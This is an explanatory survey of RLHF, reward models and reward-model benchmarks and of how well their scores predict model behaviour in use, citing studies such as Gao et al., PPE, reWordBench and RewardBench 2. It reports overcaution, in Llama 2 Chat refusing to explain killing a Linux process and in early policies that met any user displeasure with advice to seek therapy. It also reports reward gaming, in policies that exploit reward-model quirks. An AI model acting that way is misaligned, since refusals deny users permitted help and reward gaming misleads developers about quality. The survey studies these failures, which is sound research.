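# Benchmark evaluation of models trained on human feedback, and how well it predicts robustness in use

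## Human feedback training, benchmarks and robustness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Nobody can write down a rule for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. ChatGPT made the method famous later that year.

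Developers compare the resulting models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Companies use the scores to guide development and publish them when they release a model. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert says that every decision about data, settings and which version to ship is based on benchmark numbers.

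People who use the model phrase requests in their own way, hold long conversations, supply files and tools, and sometimes ask about a problem that matters a great deal to them. How well a good benchmark score predicts how the model performs in these conditions is an open question. Knowing how the training works and what each kind of score measures helps in answering it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

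RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually because its developers first trained it on example dialogues. Three steps follow.

First, the developers collect comparisons. A worker reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, normally under written instructions about which qualities to favour. Second, they train a reward model on those choices. This is typically another language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for how good an answer to a given prompt is. Third, they optimise the policy, the language model under training. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward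 model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

In that last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of people, and it only approximates their judgments. Developers therefore usually reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If they still optimise too hard against the reward model, the reward score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

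The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each item i has a hidden strength r_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

Equal strengths give 50%. Adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, so a reward score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

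For a reward model, the items are two answers to the same prompt, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the worker's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.58 higher than the rejected one, the formula gives a 64% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the loss is about 0.45. If the rejected answer scores 0.58 higher instead, the probability is 36% and the loss is about 1.02. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all comparisons stops falling.

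Leaderboards use the same formula with whole models as the items. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Arena adopted the scale of the Elo system from chess, which uses powers of 10 in place of powers of e, and Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, in its own words "a purely cosmetic transformation". With a lead of d points, the chance of winning a vote is:

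P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, d/400 is 0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model wins about 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes, leaving ties aside. The same gap is 0.58 in the reward model's units.

Small rating leads mean very little. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update announcing the switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were rated 1112 and 1106, and a 6-point lead corresponds to 50.9% of votes. Sampling error can be that large. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published leaderboard code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124, with a 95% interval from about 1118 to 1131.

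Both uses assume that one number per item can represent every judge's preferences. If half the judges want short answers and half want long ones, the formula returns a compromise that may suit neither group. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Chatbot Arena* that the error bars can still be sound when real votes do not follow the formula, provided they are computed in a robust way. But even sound error bars don't show whose preferences the number represents.

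*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The DPO loss compares each answer's probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability by more than the rejected one's. The loss still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the separate reward model's score with the change in the policy's own log-probabilities.

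### Four kinds of test

| Instrument | What it scores | What decides the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | The finished model's answers | A stored answer or a test program | MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), SWE-bench (software bugs) |
| Reward-model benchmark | The reward model | Pairs of answers with a known better one | Human comparisons held back from training |
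| Model-graded chat test | The finished model's replies to open requests | Another language model | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| Human preference vote | The finished model's replies to open requests | A person who has read both replies | Chatbot Arena |

Task benchmarks are the most common kind because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Chiang and colleagues list three limitations of these benchmarks: their questions are rarely open-ended, their test sets stay fixed and so can leak into training data, and many complex tasks have no single right answer to check responses against.

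Unlike the other benchmarks, a reward-model benchmark tests a part of the training process that users never interact with. It measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. A reward model that does well on the benchmark may still work poorly in training, because the policy being trained soon writes answers unlike any in the benchmark.

Researchers began using model-graded tests when questions became open-ended and human graders cost too much. A model, usually GPT-4 in the early tests, scores the replies in place of a person. This makes the test fast, but it adds a second approximation of human preferences to the one already in the reward model. If both overrate the same kind of answer, such as long and confident ones, training will produce more of those answers and the test score will rise.

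Human votes avoid that problem, but they record only which reply the voter liked on reading it. That may be all there is to know about a poem, but it isn't enough to judge an answer to a legal question.

### Robustness in use, and two kinds of validity

Robustness in use means that a model still behaves acceptably when conditions differ from those of the test. The conditions that matter most are the wording of the prompt, the user, the length of the interaction, the tools available and the presence of an adversary.

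Robustness to wording is the easiest kind to check. Lambert reports that changing the prompt format can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero, and that prompts can hurt performance much more easily than they can improve it. A developer can search for the phrasing that suits the model, but users don't know it.

Users differ from the workers who supplied the comparisons. Anthropic's public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness holds 338,704 conversations, all in one language, and Chiang and colleagues count 143 people who contributed to it. Their own site had drawn about 90,000 users by January 2024, in more than 100 languages, although 77% of the conversations were in English. A user asking about chest pain also has more to lose than a worker paid to compare two answers about it.

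Most tests do little to measure the effect of conversation length. The average Chatbot Arena conversation in that period had 1.3 turns, so users typically voted on a first reply. Behaviour can change in later turns. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites reports of RLHF models whose tone shifted substantially within one conversation.

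Tools have become the largest source of variation in scores. Many models now work inside a harness, the software loop that feeds them prompts, files and tool results. Lambert cites the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's own report, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one on one of the benchmark's interactive puzzle environments. He also describes how engineers running the model Kimi K2 fixed three bugs in the serving software, which raised the rate of successful tool calls from below 20% to 99.9% with the same model weights. Such scores measure the whole system, so a customer who installs the model in a different system is using a combination that the benchmark did not test.

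An adversary is a person who tries to make the model misbehave. Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists adversaries, because an adversary needs to find only one input that makes it fail. Developers and outsiders attack finished models, for instance at the red-teaming event of the DEF CON hacker convention, but Lambert and colleagues point out that reward models have received far less scrutiny.

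Two terms from testing theory help describe what goes wrong when a score does not match later behaviour. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its score predicts a later outcome that matters.

One MMLU question asks for US income per head in 1850, adjusted for inflation. Lambert calls this closer to internet trivia than to intelligence, but says the benchmark was a good measure of how much knowledge a model had picked up in its initial training. In harder benchmarks, the answer key can be wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it is probably neither noble nor a gas.

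Predictive validity also depends on which models one compares. Almost any sensible test will rank models of very different strength as users do, but it may not help a buyer choose between close rivals. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their scores on the headline benchmarks differed only slightly. Lambert judged that these differences were no guide to which model to use, and that the differences that mattered appeared in use, above all over long tasks. This is one experienced observer's opinion, unsupported by any measured outcome, but the noise in the scores makes it plausible. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran 14 models repeatedly under constant settings and found standard deviations from 0.22 points on MMLU to 1.48 on the science test GPQA. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between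 the scores in two press releases as noise.

Training towards benchmarks is another reason to expect their scores to predict robustness poorly. Lambert describes laboratories training towards 50 or more prioritised tests, and no company discloses which public benchmarks it aimed at and which it held back. A score that developers spent months trying to raise is weaker evidence about untested situations than the same score on a test they ignored.

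Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes this worse because a high score may reflect memorization. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training data from public web pages, including ones that contain benchmarks. The usual check is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Using strings of eight words, the Allen Institute for AI, which developed the open model Tülu 3, found overlaps between popular training sets and tests of truthfulness, coding, mathematics and safety. When a company keeps its training data private, outsiders rewrite the questions, for example by changing the numbers in a maths problem, and see whether the score drops. A drop suggests contamination, but the model may instead have learned one question format too well.

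### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023) were the first to state this worry in full for RLHF, in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They called the problem objective mismatch, a term from robotics and control, where a machine first learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to act. The most accurate predictor does not necessarily lead to the best actions. They argued that RLHF developers separately optimise the accuracy of the reward model, the reward that the policy earns, and the results of the final evaluation, and assume that all three improve together, although nobody had shown this.

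Each pair forms a link that can fail.

A policy trained against a reward model may learn to give answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. Engineers tend to look for stable training runs in which reward climbs steadily. Lambert and Calandra object that a reward model should be judged by whether its scores agree with later evaluations, not by how easily a policy earns reward from it.

The link between the reward model and the evaluation is the least studied. Developers pick reward models by how often they agree with human choices held back from training. The best models commonly agree 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement between people, but no one knows how much. A reward model at 70% may therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it. Either way, developers can't tell from this figure whether a better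 reward model would produce a better policy.

Lambert and Calandra think the link between the policy and the evaluation contributes least to the problem, but it is the easiest to see. Researchers can plot reward against an outside measure during training and look for the point where reward keeps rising but the outside measure stops rising.

DPO, on their account, fixes only part of this. It ties the reward model and the policy together, which largely removes the first link, but the choices of comparisons and evaluation are as open to error as before.

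*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that reviews other people's findings and reports no experiments. Its illustration of reward and evaluation diverging is a sketch. The paper establishes that the correlations had not been proven, which is a weaker claim than that they are low. Lambert and Calandra also concede that RLHF had worked well enough in ChatGPT to deserve heavy investment. All three links are within the developer's own training and evaluation process. Even if reward-model accuracy, reward and evaluation were perfectly correlated, the evaluation might still have poor predictive validity, meaning that it would be a bad forecast of what happens to users. Lambert and Calandra touch on this when they list, among the causes of mismatch, evaluations that are incomplete relative to how people use the models.

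### Post-training in 2026

The argument dates from a time when RLHF was the centre of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. By 2026 it had become one of several stages. Lambert's textbook lists three: training on example dialogues, preference training (RLHF, DPO and related methods), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a maths result with the key or running code against tests. Tülu 3 used about a million example dialogues, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Training for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 relied much more on checked answers and ended with a round that combined them with preference rewards. Some developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into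 one model; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines more than ten.

Automatic checking can replace a reward model's estimates only where a program can verify the answer. Models still learn tone, tact and when to refuse largely from preference training and the data developers choose for it.

A gap between a model's scores and its behaviour in use therefore cannot always be attributed to RLHF, and the cause can be hard to identify. For example, the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is an ordinary way to stop a program. Lambert and Calandra took such refusals as a sign of the limits of RLHF. In 2026, however, Lambert wrote that it was inaccurate to blame the training method, because Meta's guidelines for its training data set the balance between caution and helpfulness, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions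 to the model) also contributed.

Settling such a case would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, with the same prompt, filters and tools. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 make this comparison possible. The makers of the leading commercial models have not published full details of their training, so when one of these systems behaves worse than expected from its scores, outsiders can seldom tell which stage was responsible.

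## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the models trained from them

Developers choosing a reward model rarely have the resources to train a policy against every candidate, so most pick one with high accuracy on a benchmark. But as Lambert and Calandra complained, nobody had shown that this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. Several groups have since tested the link by training policies against reward models whose benchmark scores they knew. Earlier experiments had shown why the link might be weak.

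### Reward that rises while quality falls

Anthropic ran one of these experiments in 2022, while training an assistant on its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its researchers split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against reward models from one half and scored those policies with reward models from the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the independent reward models gave lower scores. Part of the reward that the policies received late in training therefore came from quirks of the reward model they were trained against. Large reward models (up to 52 billion parameters) were harder to exploit than small ones (down to 13 million).

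This check can miss mistakes that the workers shared. Both halves came from the same pool of workers, so such mistakes would affect both reward models equally and leave no gap between them. The researchers therefore also asked workers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The workers thought the policy improved a good deal, but less than the reward scores implied.

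Some early policies in the same project were clearly overoptimised. They responded to any displeasure from users with advice to seek therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

Their final reward model also became less accurate as the answers improved. It agreed with workers on 74% of pairs from the earliest assistant, 70% of pairs from an assistant that used a reward model to pick its answers, and 67% of pairs from assistants trained with RLHF. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so a reward model's accuracy on old answers is likely to overstate its accuracy on the answers a policy writes after some training.

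Measuring how reward and quality diverge takes far more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human judges. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

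They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the model's weights. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting model's by KL divergence, and worked with its square root, d. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n:

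KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. Picking the best of 60,000 raises the KL to 10 and d to about 3.2.

The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. The best place to stop is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance.

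Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the results afterwards would have been.

They explain the two constants by two faults in the proxy. Some of its errors are random noise, so a high-scoring answer has usually benefited from noise and is worse than its score suggests. This makes gains smaller than they look but cannot make quality fall. They think quality falls mostly because the policy produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding length long after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before quality dropped.

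Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. In this set-up, the KL penalty, the usual protection against overoptimisation, gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

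A better remedy may be to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and if α and β stay the same, the formula gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the gain from working in rounds is βd log k. This is a calculation, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Anthropic had, however, tried something close to it. Its researchers trained one policy on comparisons of early answers only, and another on an equal number of comparisons that included answers from later, better policies. Workers clearly preferred the second.

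Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula still described the curve, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. In their model the best possible gain grows roughly as

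√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Allowing more drift than log M supports brings nothing and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly: going from a thousand to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by about 40%.

They tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in most settings. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

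All of these curves use a model as the gold standard, either a reward model or GPT-4. The experiments therefore show what happens when a proxy differs from its labeller, but not when the labeller differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Finding out which reward models produce policies that people like requires human judgments of those policies.

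### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments to test which measures in its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predicted the performance of models trained with the reward models.

PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors on pairs of answers from 20 well-known models. The second uses questions with checkable answers from five task benchmarks. For each question, it includes 32 answers from the same model and tests whether a reward model scores the correct ones higher.

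For the experiment they chose nine reward models, mostly recent ones that did well on RewardBench, until then the standard benchmark. They used each to train the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in the same way:

1. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored all 16. Its favourite became the "chosen" answer, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" answer. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
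3. They trained the base model on the resulting 8,000 pairs with DPO.

The nine trained models differed only in which reward model had picked their training pairs. Frick and colleagues put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 blind votes between pairs of these models.

The win rates in the table below come from applying the Arena formula to the rating gaps. The last column gives the share of PPE's checkable pairs in which the reward model ranked the correct answer higher.

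| Reward model used | Arena score | 95% interval | Expected win rate against base | Accuracy on checkable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 54% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 52% | 61% |
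| None (the base model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 50% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 50% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49% | 61% |

Training with the best reward model raised the base model's score by 38 points, which means the trained model wins about 55% of votes against the base model. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored only 50 points above the base model without further training.

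Four of the nine reward models produced a model whose interval lies entirely above the base model's. The intervals of those four overlap one another, so the votes don't establish which was best. The other five produced models that voters could not clearly tell from the base. Four of these scored slightly below it, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment. Size did not help within the InternLM2 family either. The model trained with the 7-billion-parameter version scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, and their intervals do not overlap.

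Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models that voters liked less, so a developer choosing among them would have done better to ignore RewardBench. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine from among the strong performers, so the differences between their scores were small, and a correlation over a narrow range can easily turn negative. The result therefore doesn't mean that a bad RewardBench score is a good sign, but it does mean that the top of the ranking was no guide to which of the top models to use.

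PPE better predicted how the trained models would perform. The best single predictor was accuracy on the human votes, meaning how often the reward model agreed with a visitor's choice between two answers, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the final Arena scores. Measures of whether a reward model put the 20 well-known models in the right order had almost no correlation with those scores. A reward model can rank models correctly while misjudging many individual answers, and in training it judges individual answers.

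Frick and colleagues also split the votes into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts, and scored each reward model near the bottom of its range across categories instead of by its average. Accuracy then predicted slightly better still, with the correlation rising to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This explanation fits reinforcement learning better than their own experiment, where DPO worked from a fixed set of answers and the policy could not search for weaknesses. A simpler explanation may be that a reward model that is poor at maths picks bad pairs for the maths prompts, and the policy learns from them.

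Both correlations are imprecise. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 under the usual assumptions, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is not meaningful by itself. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many categories and reported which did best, which makes the best measure look better than it is. PPE's human votes and the votes that decided the outcome both came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that gives high scores to the responses Arena visitors prefer should do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation with PPE's human votes dropped a little, while the correlation with its checkable questions did not change.

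Frick and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one base model and one training method, DPO. DPO is less prone to overoptimisation than methods in which the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, and those methods may need reward models with different qualities.

### Shortcuts in the benchmark

A high RewardBench score might mislead, partly because a reward model can pick the better answers for the wrong reasons. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, and by 2025 the best reward models picked the better answer at least 95% of the time. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would still pick it after changes that should not matter.

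Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to the RewardBench pairs. Some were paraphrases or typing errors like those users make, some added harmless clutter such as extra quotation marks around both answers, and others were aimed at one subject. In the maths questions, for example, every correct answer ended with the result in a LaTeX box and every wrong answer put it under a heading that read "Answer", so a reward model could score well from the layout alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

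All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance under the more adversarial changes. The ranking also shifted. The classifier (a reward model that outputs only a score) that ranked first on the original questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes, such as encoding the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher, are too rare in ordinary use to be a fair test of it. But paraphrases and typos are common, and a policy in training will produce far more variety than either.

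Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. The usual loss for their kind of reward model is the squared difference between its score for an answer and the score that human annotators gave. They added a second term, the squared difference between its scores for the answer and for a paraphrase of the answer:

loss = (score − human score)² + α(score − score of paraphrase)²

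Training on paraphrases alone also made the reward model more robust to most of the other changes. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 8.7 points, down from 16.6.

The new reward model scored lower than one trained in the ordinary way in all four subject areas of the original RewardBench, including 66.4% against 70.6% on the harder chat questions. But when Wu and colleagues used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, or to pick answers for further training, the new one gave better results in every comparison, winning up to 59% of the time. A language model, Llama 3 70B, judged the answers, so it is not known whether people would have agreed.

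### RewardBench 2 and the family of the policy

The Allen Institute for AI replaced its RewardBench benchmark with *RewardBench 2* in 2025. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on the two benchmarks and found that they matched less well for other developers' models than for their own. They took this as a hint that other developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

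RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users typed to a chatbot, and the researchers checked them for overlap with twenty common task benchmarks. Most prompts come with four answers, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score with two answers. The prompts cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should put "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer and score them about the same, because a strong preference for "red" would give the policy an arbitrary habit.

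Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest average in the published results is 84.1%, but the model that achieved it scores only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then tested how well the scores predicted results in two uses. For best-of-n, they used one model to generate 16 answers to each question in seven task benchmarks, took the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and marked those answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Because this correlation is based on 113 reward models with a wide range of scores, it is much more reliable than any based on nine.

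The results were different for training. The RewardBench 2 paper trained policies with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, against 17 reward models. The starting policy, an early version of Tülu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 over nine task benchmarks. The same model trained with DPO on comparable data averaged 60.3. Among reward models related to the policy, those with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced poor results, but higher scores made little difference above about 50. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies close to the DPO result.

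Other top-scoring reward models, which Malik and colleagues had built from a different model than the policy, did badly. For example, they used a reward model based on Meta's Llama Instruct to train a Tülu policy. Even this mismatched pair is closely related, because both models descend from the same Llama 3.1 base and differ only in later training. Some of the mismatched reward models hardly improved the policy, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Performance dropped less when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than those in the PPO run. Other reward-model benchmarks also failed to predict these cases.

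The overoptimisation experiments help explain the contrast with best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among 16 answers from the original model, whereas PPO changes the model and can lead it towards answers that the reward model was not trained to score. Malik and colleagues do not establish why a shared origin should protect against this. Model family also does not explain the votes in the PPE experiment, where an InternLM2 reward model improved a Llama policy and a Llama-based reward model from Skywork did not. That experiment used DPO, so the benefit of a shared origin may be specific to methods like PPO.

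Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring model. They conclude that a decent benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Their results support using the benchmark to discard poor reward models but not to choose between good ones for training, at least when success is measured by task benchmarks without human participants.

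### Correct verdicts for poor reasons

By 2026 many reward models no longer output only a score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two answers and then names the better one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B is a larger model built for judging.

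| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Qwen3-8B was trained twice with the same settings, once with Qwen3-14B as judge and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score over a set of task and chat benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

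Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written assessments. When a user's presentation has gone badly, for example, a judge may correctly prefer a comforting reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. The benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but in training the policy earns reward for bullet points whether or not it is comforting. To count such cases, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then decide whether the judge's reasoning matched it. When RRM-32B reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasoning failed this check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was as wide or nearly as wide on the other two benchmarks.

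They then scored each judge by how often both its verdict and its reasoning were right. Across the judges they used for training, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. The correlation for verdict accuracy alone was 0.22 to 0.38.

The collapse under RRM-32B is strong evidence that judges with similar accuracy can produce very different training outcomes, since one clear case is enough to show this. The high correlations deserve more caution because they come from only a handful of judges, whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Lai and colleagues had also trained some of the judges to do well on the stricter score. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them, which gives an advantage to judges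 whose reasoning resembles Gemini's. The researchers did compare its checking with that of human annotators and judged it reliable.

Whether a policy appears to improve also depends on the tests used. The best judge that Lai and colleagues trained raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7, but all of that gain came from three tests of general conversation. On one of these, Arena-Hard, which a model grades, the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Scores on the five tests of maths, science, coding and following precise instructions fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

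## Llama 2 chat models: benchmark scores compared with human ratings

When companies release a model, most of the scores they publish come from task benchmarks, which test the finished model. The best evidence that such scores track people's opinions comes from a study of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 160 benchmark scores with the judgements of 2,104 paid annotators and found that, on most of the benchmarks, the models the annotators preferred also scored higher. If that holds generally, benchmarks can replace a lot of human rating, which is slow, expensive and noisy.

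The four models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained them on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words), then on example dialogues, then with RLHF. The human ratings covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns, on subjects from soup recipes and career advice to code and safety. At least three annotators compared each Llama response or conversation with one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and rated their preference from 1 to 7. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's ratings within 55 categories, then correlated the averages in every category with the scores on every benchmark.

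Scores on tests with an answer key agreed with human ratings of open-ended answers. The tests that agreed most closely included MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology, tests of common sense, reading and trivia, and a test of whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual habits, which users clearly want. Tests of university science and of recognising hate speech mostly agreed with the ratings weakly or not at all.

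The pattern did not hold in some areas. On safety prompts, and on prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse human ratings. Ratings for language help and open questions did not correlate with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into harmful answers, or that existing safety benchmarks are poor.

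### What four models can show

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways. A benchmark that ranked them at random would match the human order 1 time in 24, so about seven of 160 independent benchmarks of this kind would match it perfectly by chance. About 27 would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.8, because an order with one pair of neighbours swapped still has a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation can also be high by chance. For four points drawn at random from normal distributions, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one correlation in 20 exceeds 0.9.

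*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, cites advice to use at least ten models when estimating how well benchmarks agree. It uses fifteen and reports a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero. The same formula, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.58 for four models.

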